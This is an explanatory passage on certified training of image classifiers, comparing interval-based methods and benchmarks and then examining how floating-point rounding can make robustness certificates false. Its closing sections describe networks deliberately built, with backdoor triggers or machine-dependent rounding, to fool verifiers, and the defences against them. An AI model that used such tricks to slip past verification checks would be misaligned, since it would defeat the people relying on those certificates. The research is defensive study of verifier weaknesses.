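Gowal and colleagues saw that networks adapt until intervals become tight. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out what conditions the weights must meet for this to happen. They measure tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval, so 1 means the interval is exact.

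In the example network, the true range has width w and the interval has width 3w. The ratio is one third whatever w is, so shrinking w makes the proof succeed without making the intervals more accurate. Lowering the weight on h₂ to 0.4 while leaving the weight on h₁ at 1 gives a true range of width 1.6 and an interval of width 2.4, which raises the ratio to two thirds. The input x affects f through two paths with opposite signs, which partly cancel. Interval arithmetic ignores this cancellation, so weakening one path makes the intervals more accurate.

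For a network of two linear layers without ReLUs, Mao and colleagues proved that intervals are exact on every box only if no such cancellation occurs, which means that all paths from any one input to any one output must have the same sign. If no weight is zero, this severely limits what the network can compute. With ten inputs and ten outputs, for example, the layers combine into a table of 100 numbers. Only 19 of their signs are free, and those determine the other 81.

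ReLU networks show a similar pattern. When Mao and colleagues trained four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, the ratio was 0.001 after PGD training and 0.803 after interval training. Standard accuracy was 81.2% with PGD training and 63.0% with interval training. At larger radii, the ratio after interval training reached 0.98.

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) makes tightness an explicit goal. The method runs the real network on the input that the relaxation treats as the worst, and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between the real margin and the relaxed one. If the two are equal, the bound is exact for that image. But the difference can also shrink while both margins get worse, so training still has to raise the bound itself.

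A proof doesn't require high tightness if a stronger verifier does the checking. In one setting of *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified-training methods, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had tightness ratios close to zero. In other cases, networks with similar ratios differed widely in certified accuracy. Much of the distortion that interval training causes is therefore avoidable.

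### Losses that no longer bound the worst case

Müller and colleagues reduced the distortion with a method called SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a point in the neighbourhood with a high loss.
2. Place a small box of radius λε around that point, and move it if necessary so that it stays inside the neighbourhood.
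3. Compute the interval loss on the small box only.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary interval training, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training. Values in between, which shrink the box, help considerably because interval errors grow faster than the size of the box. Under an assumption about the neurons' inputs that roughly fits trained networks, halving the box size more than halves the average interval width after a ReLU layer.

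In the example network with w = 1 and λ = 0.25, if the attack finds the worst input, x = −1, the box is [−1, −0.5]. There h₂ is always zero and intervals give the exact minimum of 0.5, so there is no reason for training to shrink w. But if the attack gets stuck at x = 0.5, the box is [0.25, 0.75] and the lower bound is 1, which is higher than the true minimum. If the constant were lowered to −0.1, there would be counterexamples near x = −1, but the bound on this box would still be positive, at 0.4.

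SABR's loss is therefore not a sound bound on the worst case, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. It can be close to zero while counterexamples remain outside the box. This doesn't produce false certificates, because a separate verifier checks the whole neighbourhood after training. Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier.

The training signal and the final test now differ. At λ = 1, the choice between intervals and MN-BaB for verification hardly mattered. As λ fell, the number of images certified with intervals dropped quickly, although training still used intervals. The number certified with MN-BaB rose at first, because the networks had become more accurate, and then fell, because they had become too hard to verify even with MN-BaB.

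This is partly explained by how many ReLUs can switch on or off within a neighbourhood, since branch and bound may have to split on each of them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of ReLUs that could switch was 1.2% after interval training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after PGD training. These figures come from interval bounds, which probably overstate the share for the PGD network. Even so, a SABR network is only a little more work to verify than an interval-trained one.

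De Palma and colleagues showed that simpler mixtures work as well. Their MTL-IBP loss is

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

where L_adv is the loss on the input that an attack finds. CC-IBP averages the two margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if a single setting, such as α, moves it continuously from the attack's loss up to the verifier's. SABR qualifies too, with λ in the role of α.

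In the example with w = 1, a stuck attack finds a margin of 1.5, while interval bounds give −0.5. With α = ½, CC-IBP averages these to 0.5 and gets a loss of 0.47, which happens to be the true worst-case loss. MTL-IBP overestimates that loss at 0.59, and Exp-IBP underestimates it at 0.44.

The most accurate estimate of the worst-case loss does not necessarily train the best network. De Palma and colleagues found that the best networks came from settings that overestimated this loss at a radius of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. They measured this on CIFAR-10 images kept out of training, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per wrong class to approximate the true worst-case loss. The best α for MTL-IBP was between 0.001 and 0.01 at the smaller radius and about 0.5 at the larger one. With careful tuning, the different formulas gave similar results, so the freedom to adjust α seems to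 matter more than the exact form of the loss.

The best α also depends on the final verifier, since a less precise verifier needs a larger α. The final verifier therefore influences training indirectly. Researchers train many networks with different settings and use its verdicts to choose the best one, even though gradient descent doesn't use them. For their main comparison, De Palma and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings on the same test images they used to report accuracy. The certificates for those images remain valid, but the reported accuracy may be slightly higher than it would be on new images. Uneven tuning also distorts comparisons between methods. When Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same tuning budget, they found less recent progress than earlier publications had suggested.

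## Do certified networks become more robust, or only easier to verify?

Certified accuracy can rise because training removes counterexamples, or only because it makes existing robustness easier to prove. In the two-ReLU example, shrinking a weight made the property provable with interval bounds but left the true worst case unchanged. Researchers can't separate these effects using certified accuracy alone, so they compare it with other measurements of the same network.

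### Four accuracies

The quantity that matters is true robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly everywhere within the radius. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible, but four other figures bracket it:

standard accuracy ≥ attack accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy ≥ accuracy certified by a complete verifier ≥ accuracy certified by the training verifier

The last inequality can fail if the complete verifier runs out of time on an image that simple intervals can handle. The gaps mean different things:

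- Images between standard and attack accuracy have a known counterexample.
- Images between attack accuracy and the complete verifier's figure are undecided, because nobody has found either a counterexample or a proof.
- Images between the two certified figures are robust, but proving it takes more than the training verifier's bounds. This gap reflects only the difficulty of the proof.

These figures sometimes show which of two networks is more robust. If network A's certified accuracy is higher than network B's attack accuracy, then A is more robust on those test images, even against attacks that haven't been discovered yet.

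### Reading the benchmark

*CTBENCH* trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with many methods and tuned each one systematically. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reaches a standard accuracy of 91.27%. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training than PGD. The certified figures come from the complete verifier MN-BaB, which was given up to 1,000 seconds per image.

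| Radius | Training method | Standard | Attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 | about 72% |
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0 | about 72% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 | about 36% |
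| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0 | about 42% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 0.77% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61% |

The "about 0" entries are based on only ten images per network, none of which MN-BaB could certify in time. A larger test supports these entries for CIFAR-10. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) ran a complete verifier on 500 images for similar PGD-trained networks and certified 1.2% of the images at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

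At 2/255, the PGD network's true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anything up to 72.41%. The IBP network's is known to within 11 images in 10,000, but it is at least 16 points below the PGD network's accuracy under attack. IBP made the network very easy to verify and much less accurate.

SABR and MTL-IBP partly reverse this. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 64.41% is higher than the IBP network's attack accuracy of 56.10%, so the MTL-IBP network is provably more robust at this radius. It is also harder to verify, with about 30 times as many undecided images.

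It is less certain that MTL-IBP also beats adversarial training. It could only do so if AutoAttack missed counterexamples for more than 472 of the 10,000 images on the PGD-trained network, which seems unlikely at such a small radius. When Tjeng and colleagues checked an adversarially trained MNIST network exactly, they found that the PGD attack had missed counterexamples for about 70 of 10,000 images, and AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD.

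At 8/255, the certified networks are almost as accurate under attack as the PGD network. The IBP network would be more robust than the PGD network if AutoAttack had missed existing adversarial examples for just 66 images on the latter. But EDAC is about six points more accurate under attack than any of them, and the certified networks' standard accuracy is 24 to 30 points lower than the PGD network's.

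Much of the robustness lost at 2/255 comes from images that certified networks misclassify even without an attack. Of the images that the PGD network classifies correctly, 82% are still classified correctly under attack. For the certified networks, the share of correctly classified images that are proven robust is 83% for IBP and 82% for both SABR and MTL-IBP. But these ratios are easy to inflate, because a network that misclassifies difficult images is measured only on the ones that are easiest to protect.

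Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and checked them using CROWN, a fast verifier, without branch and bound. At 2/255, CROWN certified 53.21% of images for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. But IBP came last in the main table, which uses a complete verifier, so judging networks by a fast verifier would have favoured the least robust of the three. For the published MTL-IBP network, the fast method certified 51.35% of images and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. At 8/255 the two figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so the choice of verifier mattered much less.

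### Evidence of real robustness

Some certified networks are provably more robust than an adversarially trained baseline. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, the best network in *CTBENCH* had a certified accuracy of 93.95%, while the PGD network had an accuracy of 93.83% under attack. The difference is only 12 images, and EDAC reached 95.02% under attack. The best network was trained with TAPS, which uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

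The case is clearer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, above the PGD network's attack accuracy of 35.93%. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any input value, so a margin above 2ε is enough to prove robustness. The low certified accuracy of ReLU networks at this radius is thus partly due to their architecture and training methods.

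Accuracy under attack gives evidence of robustness that doesn't depend on the verifier. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma et al.) tuned certified training for this accuracy instead of for certificates. The Exp-IBP loss prevented catastrophic overfitting and, in some settings, matched or beat five-step PGD training while using only one-step attacks. With shallower networks and longer training, plain IBP beat ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

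Plain IBP training uses no attacks, so these networks could not have adapted to them. Overfitting the interval verifier does not easily explain their good results under attack, because the attacks use different calculations. But the advantage appeared only at large radii, where adversarial training is weakest, and Exp-IBP's results depended on the settings.

De Palma and colleagues also found that networks trained only on attacks had lower interval loss when the attacks used more steps, although the training did not reward tight intervals. Training on multi-step attacks makes a network more nearly linear around each image. This removes counterexamples and tightens the bounds, so robustness and ease of verification partly come from the same change.

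*CTBENCH* also tested its MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption that were absent from training. Certified training improved robustness to many of them but made networks worse at handling changes in brightness. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently handle corruptions better, so small differences in certified accuracy are weak evidence of differences in robustness outside the specification.

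### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks do better on unmodified and attacked images, while certified networks are the ones with proofs. Distillation tries to combine these strengths by training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. De Palma used PGD-trained teachers with the same architecture as their students, so each pair makes a fairly direct comparison:

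| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
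| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

The adversarially trained teachers have higher standard and attack accuracy than their students in every pair. If attack accuracy is a fair measure of robustness, certified training mainly made these networks easier to verify and slightly less robust. Adversarially trained networks usually can't be verified, but the verifier proved the TinyImageNet teacher robust on 17.4% of images. The TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy is higher than its AutoAttack accuracy because the certified figures cover only 500 images, while the AutoAttack figure covers the full test set.

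The gap to RobustBench's leading network is much larger, but that network is far bigger than these student networks and was trained on extra images, so the pairs in the table are better evidence about the effect of certified training.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that compares the student's features (the outputs of its last hidden layer) with the teacher's. For each feature, the method forms a small range by mixing the student's value on the attacked image with its interval limits. It then squares the distance from the teacher's value on the unmodified image to the farther end of that range. For example, if the attacked value is 1, the interval runs from 0 to 3, and the limits have a weight of 0.1, the range is 0.9 to 1.2. If the teacher's value is 1.1, the farther end is 0.9, and the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04.

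Over six repetitions on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the penalty raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, attack accuracy from 69.03% to 70.62% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved, from 54.13% to 55.18%. At 2/255, increasing the penalty's weight kept improving standard and attack accuracy, but certified accuracy peaked and then fell as the networks became too hard to verify.

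Melis and colleagues instead compare the class probabilities that the two networks give. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α·L_ver

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, x_adv is the image an attack finds, and L_ver is the interval loss. Imitation gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the ideal margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it already is. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the attack part of the loss smoother, though they don't test that explanation separately.

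In a comparison using the same teacher, settings and verifier, AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.20% and an attack accuracy of 68.38% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while CC-Dist had 59.80% and 69.97%. AD-CERT leads by 5.4 points in certified accuracy, but CC-Dist's network could be the more robust of the two, because about 10% of its images withstood the attack but were not certified. The settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, which probably exaggerates its lead. With De Palma's own settings, CC-Dist came within a point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy.

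### What changes inside the network

At small radii, *CTBENCH* found that certified accuracy fell steadily from one method to the next as the networks' intervals became tighter. One would expect the opposite if certified training worked only by fitting networks to interval arithmetic.

At large radii, where all the networks were much tighter, loosening the constraint on the weights helped in some cases and hurt in others. This fits the main table, where SABR and MTL-IBP improve greatly on IBP at 2/255 but hardly raise certified accuracy at 8/255.

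The number of ReLUs that can switch on or off within a neighbourhood is a better guide to the difficulty of a proof. Intervals overestimate this number, so the *CTBENCH* team also counted switches directly, by running 50 noisy copies of each image through the network. The direct count is a lower limit because 50 copies can miss some switches. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two methods give these ranges:

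| Training method | Observed to switch | Might switch, according to intervals |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

A verifier that starts from intervals may have to consider 342 of every 10,000 ReLUs in the MTL-IBP network, although only about 153 visibly switch. Part of the difficulty of verifying the network therefore comes from loose bounds rather than from its behaviour.

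Attacks are also more reliable when fewer ReLUs switch, because each switch changes the gradient that an attack follows. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many switching ReLUs as the EDAC network. Accuracy under attack is therefore probably closer to true robust accuracy for a certified network than for an adversarially trained one, which slightly weakens the evidence that the teachers are more robust.

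IBP also tends to switch neurons off altogether, since a neuron that always outputs zero adds nothing to the width of an interval. This looks like a clear adaptation to the verifier, but it is not always harmful. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left even fewer neurons active than IBP did, and still had higher standard and certified accuracy. At 0.3, both kept more neurons active than IBP did.

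Different certified networks tend to fail on the same images. *CTBENCH* compared six MNIST networks, each trained with a different certified method at a radius of 0.3. All six failed on 452 of the 10,000 images. If their failures were independent, they would have had almost none in common. Some images may be hard to classify robustly, but all six methods rely on intervals, so the shared failures may also come from a shared weakness in training.

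### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most certified-training methods have settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues compared each method's whole trade-off curve. For each method, dataset and radius, they automatically searched 300 combinations of settings. They kept the networks that no other network from the same method beat on both standard and certified accuracy, then ran a complete verifier on a selection of them.

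On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, a hyperparameter search removed much of MTL-IBP's apparent lead over IBP. In earlier publications, MTL-IBP led an improved version of IBP by 4.4 points of standard accuracy and 0.5 points of certified accuracy. After the search, IBP reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% for MTL-IBP. IBP had mostly needed better tuning, particularly more weight on the ordinary loss during training.

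Newer methods kept a large lead at small radii. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 79.87% standard and 64.54% certified accuracy, while the IBP network with the best certified accuracy reached 69.18% and 55.99%. Earlier work had underestimated the newer methods too. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, a SABR network reached 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy, compared with 30.58% and 20.96% in *CTBENCH*.

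The search may still have missed good networks, because it used fast verifiers to choose which ones to keep. For ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the rankings by fast and complete verification had a correlation of only 0.33 (1 would mean the same order). At 8/255 the correlation was 0.98.

### Ordinary overfitting

Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of a single image, so certified accuracy can be much higher on the training images than on new ones.

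*CTBENCH* found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly in this ordinary sense. It penalized the total size of the weights, increasing the penalty until results on training and held-out images roughly matched. The gap between the two is therefore small by design in its final networks.

The penalty had a modest effect on held-out images. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.45% without a penalty, 55.99% with a small one and 54.11% with one five times as large. At 8/255, even the small penalty lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%. IBP already restricts the weights severely at that radius, so the network probably underfits the data, and the penalty makes this worse.

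Choosing settings on the test images, a common practice, can also inflate results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, and used the test images only at the end. At 2/255, the curves were worse for every method. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier results substantially overstated how well certified networks do on new images.

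Small differences between methods mean little. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a percentage point for certified accuracies like these. Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed could shift results by a similar amount. The certified accuracies of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255 in the main table differ by only 0.13 points.

### Certified networks that are hard to verify

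Recent certified networks are hard to verify again. In Kaulen's test for the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six MTL-IBP networks undecided. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2/255 accounted for 2,091 of these, according to figures published by Ladner and colleagues.

One of those two networks is a wider version of the other. The narrower one had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider one, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider one may be more robust. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images were undecided for either width.

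The competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark contains 60 questions about these networks. Kaulen chose them to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer in 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes per question, α,β-CROWN answered 38 in the competition, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. The next best tool answered 33. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. This suggests that most counterexamples in the set are easy to find and that many of the unanswered questions concern images on which the networks are robust. This evidence is weak, however, because both tools would miss well-hidden counterexamples.

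Longer time limits may not be the best response. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left their CIFAR-10 trade-off curves unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend developing training methods whose networks take little compute to verify. This would make guarantees easier to obtain, but it would also make being easy to verify an explicit goal, and at 2/255 the certified networks that were easiest to verify have also been the least robust.

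## Can rounding error make a certificate false?

Several groups have found false certificates by exploiting the fact that the proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Some of these certificates were for networks that nobody had tampered with. The comparisons between certified and adversarially trained networks were made on the assumption that every certificate was true.

### Precision and order

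Computers store most numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. With 24 digits, a computer can store 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly but not 16,777,217, which it rounds back to 16,777,216. The result of adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ therefore depends on the format and on the order:

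| Calculation | Exact answer | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't fix the order. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines.

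Rounding errors are normally tiny, at most about 6 parts in 100 million for each single-precision operation, but they can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the sigmoid and which takes less computation. Its exact value always increases with x, but its single-precision value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

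Rounding can make a certificate false in three places:

- **The verifier's own arithmetic.** The verifier may round a lower bound upwards, so that a margin slightly below zero appears to be above it.
- **The network's arithmetic.** Even a verifier that calculates perfectly proves the property for an idealised network. When two classes have almost equal scores, the network that actually runs can pick the other one.
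- **The deployment.** A proof that allows for rounding on one machine may not hold on another that adds the same numbers in a different order.

### False certificates for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. It describes the network with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables, and a mixed-integer solver then searches for the lowest margin. Jia and Rinard trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using PGD, with an extra loss term that makes networks faster to verify. They built no weakness into them. The attack works as follows:

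1. Take a test image that the verifier certifies, and darken it until the network is only just robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the neighbourhood with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that input at random, by about one part in five million at a time, until rounding pushes the margin below zero.

Such borderline images exist for practically every network. As an image changes gradually from one the verifier certifies to one it doesn't, the worst-case margin passes through every value in between, including values smaller than the rounding error.

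Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of the two datasets with five ways of computing a convolution, and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them, and the other four methods for between 8 and 18 each. These figures measure how often the search succeeded. The false certificates were all for darkened images, so the attack did not refute the certificates of the original test images.

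Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a property that only just holds. This looseness provides an accidental safety margin against rounding error. They did mislead CROWN, but only with a network built for the purpose.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates for unaltered test images. They looked at the certified radius, the largest distance within which a classifier's answer is guaranteed not to change. For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes, the exact radius is

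R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and distance means straight-line distance. The computed value can be slightly too large. Jin and colleagues moved each image by the computed radius straight towards the other class, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. In one case the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and they found a counterexample at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

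For neural networks, the researchers moved an image until the network changed its answer, then used a verifier to try to certify the network as robust out to that exact distance. The table shows how often they obtained a false certificate.

| Source of the certificate | Classifier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | Random linear classifiers with many inputs | about 50% |
| Exact formula | Linear classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits | 0% to 23.24% |
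| β-CROWN | Network with 1 hidden neuron, weights kept positive | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer solver | Network with 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 15.83% |
| Mixed-integer solver | The same, weights kept positive | 60.76% |
| Randomized smoothing, 100 noisy copies | Network with 100 hidden neurons | up to 21.11% |
| Randomized smoothing, 10,000 noisy copies | The same | up to 4.79% |

No adversary built these classifiers, although keeping the weights positive made two of the networks easier to attack. About half the random classifiers were vulnerable because rounding is about as likely to raise the radius as to lower it.

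These rates are weak evidence about certificates at a radius chosen in advance, because Jin and colleagues fitted each radius to a counterexample they already had. Some of the counterexamples may also lie just outside the certified radius, since the computer rounds the distance to them too. For linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues repeated the attack with a guaranteed upper limit on that distance. The rate for random classifiers fell from about 50% to about 5%, and the highest rate for MNIST digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not repeat the neural network attacks with this limit, so the true rates for networks could also be much lower.

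The results for randomized smoothing probably reflect sampling error more than rounding error. Both the certificate and the classifier's answer depend on random noise, and Jin and colleagues tried 1,000 altered versions of each image, any of which could change the answer by chance. The rate fell sharply when they used more noisy copies, as expected of sampling error, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

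### Certificates at a fixed radius

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested certificates at commonly used radii. These certificates rely on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change with the input. If the margin at an image is greater than L·ε, no input within distance ε can bring it down to zero. The certifier, developed by Tobler and colleagues, calculates in exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding could make a certificate false.

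Murray first searched for false certificates at any radius and stopped after finding 30 for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. These certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ and were for altered images that lay almost on the boundary between two classes. Murray then ran a PGD attack around every certified test image at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3 and found no false certificates.

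An attack can miss counterexamples, but Murray also developed a certifier that accounts for the network's rounding. It confirmed nearly all the MNIST certificates, with the share of test images certified falling from 95.74% to 95.65%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 32.95%, so more than a quarter of those certificates remain unconfirmed, though no one has refuted any of them.

False certificates are so rare at a fixed radius because rounding errors are small. If the worst-case margins of a set of images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding could shift a margin by a millionth, only about one image in a million would have a margin close enough to zero for rounding to matter. Lower precision makes false certificates more likely. When Murray ran the same networks in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009.

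### Networks built to mislead a verifier

The risk is greater if an adversary supplies the network. A company might accept an outside developer's network because a verifier certifies it, but the developer could have designed the network to exploit the verifier's errors.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified as robust. Rounding inside the solver made the computed robustness differ from the actual robustness. Murray describes these networks as containing backdoors, so a particular trigger input makes them misbehave despite the certificate. A verifier that keeps track of its rounding errors can avoid this attack.

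Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that keeping track of those errors isn't enough. Their networks respond to features of the machine they run on, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers. A network behaves as the verifier predicts on one machine but swaps the classes on another. These networks misled every verifier tested.

In the sum at the start of this section, for example, a verifier that cancels the two large numbers first gets exactly 1 without rounding, so it has no error to track. A machine that adds the 1 first gets 0, so the verifier's answer is wrong for that machine even though it is correct in exact arithmetic.

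Murray demonstrated the same weakness in certificates based on Lipschitz constants. The altered networks contain very large internal values that cancel at the output. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, but in single precision the rounding errors of the large values remain after the values cancel. This made the errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and Tobler and colleagues' certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. The attack refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10.

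### Could training drift into these errors?

The built networks prove that weights with large, exploitable rounding errors exist, but not that training would find them. Only the ordinary networks provide evidence about that, and their false certificates were all in borderline cases. No experiment tested it directly by comparing the number of false certificates before and after training against a verifier.

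Murray's search at fixed radii is the most relevant evidence, because the three networks came from a training method that optimises this same type of certificate. The search found no false certificates among the certified test images, where they would be likely to appear if such training tended to exploit rounding.

Gradient descent also does little to steer a network toward exploiting rounding error. The usual rules for computing gradients treat every addition and multiplication as exact, so the gradient contains no information about which weights would produce a helpful rounding error. Training on interval bounds also shrinks the weights, which tends to keep the rounded numbers small.

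Training could still increase the risk indirectly. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, the success rate was 15.83% for an unrestricted network and 60.76% for one whose weights were kept positive. This compares only two networks, and the restricted one was also much less accurate, but it suggests that a constraint chosen for convenience can affect the risk. Certified training also tightens a verifier's bounds, which removes some of the accidental safety margin that Jia and Rinard saw with CROWN.

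Rounding error seems more likely to make a certificate false after counterexample-guided repair than after certified training. The usual certified-training losses keep falling as the margin grows, so training pushes margins well above zero. The repair method of Boetius and colleagues changes a network as little as possible, and the smallest sufficient change often leaves the worst case exactly at the limit. In their example f(x) = θ − x, the repair loop ends at θ = 1, where the lowest output is exactly zero. With a more complicated network, rounding could determine whether the property holds. Requiring the output to stay slightly above the limit would avoid this.

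Rounding can also produce false counterexamples, as dReal's tolerance does for controllers. Manino and colleagues translated problems from the verification competition into C programs and found that, for 2 of 208 properties, none of the known counterexamples still worked.

### Safety margins, outward rounding and fixed-point arithmetic

The simplest protection is to claim slightly less than was verified, for instance a radius of 0.09999 after verifying 0.1. This takes almost no extra computation, and for ordinary networks in single precision it would probably prevent most false certificates. But no fixed margin is large enough for every network. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with counterexamples more than 0.1 inside the computed radius. Jia and Rinard note that an adversary can rescale a network's scores to make the errors as large as necessary.

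With outward rounding, the verifier stores each number as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. This guarantees that the interval contains the exact value despite rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2], which contains the correct answer, 1. When Jin and colleagues used outward rounding to compute the radius for random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to zero.

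This interval also contains 0, which a single-precision network would compute in that order. But if the verifier cancels the large numbers first, outward rounding gives exactly [1, 1], which excludes 0. The verifier therefore has to use the same order and precision as the deployed network, or allow for every order that might occur. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

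They also consider solving the mixed-integer problem exactly, using fractions. This would probably be too slow, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which the standard libraries don't offer.

Fixed-point arithmetic changes the network instead. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so additions are exact in any order as long as the total doesn't grow too large. Jia and Rinard describe how to get the same benefit on ordinary hardware. If the correct result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the total rounding error is always below 0.005, rounding a computed value of 0.1234 to the nearest multiple recovers the correct 0.12.

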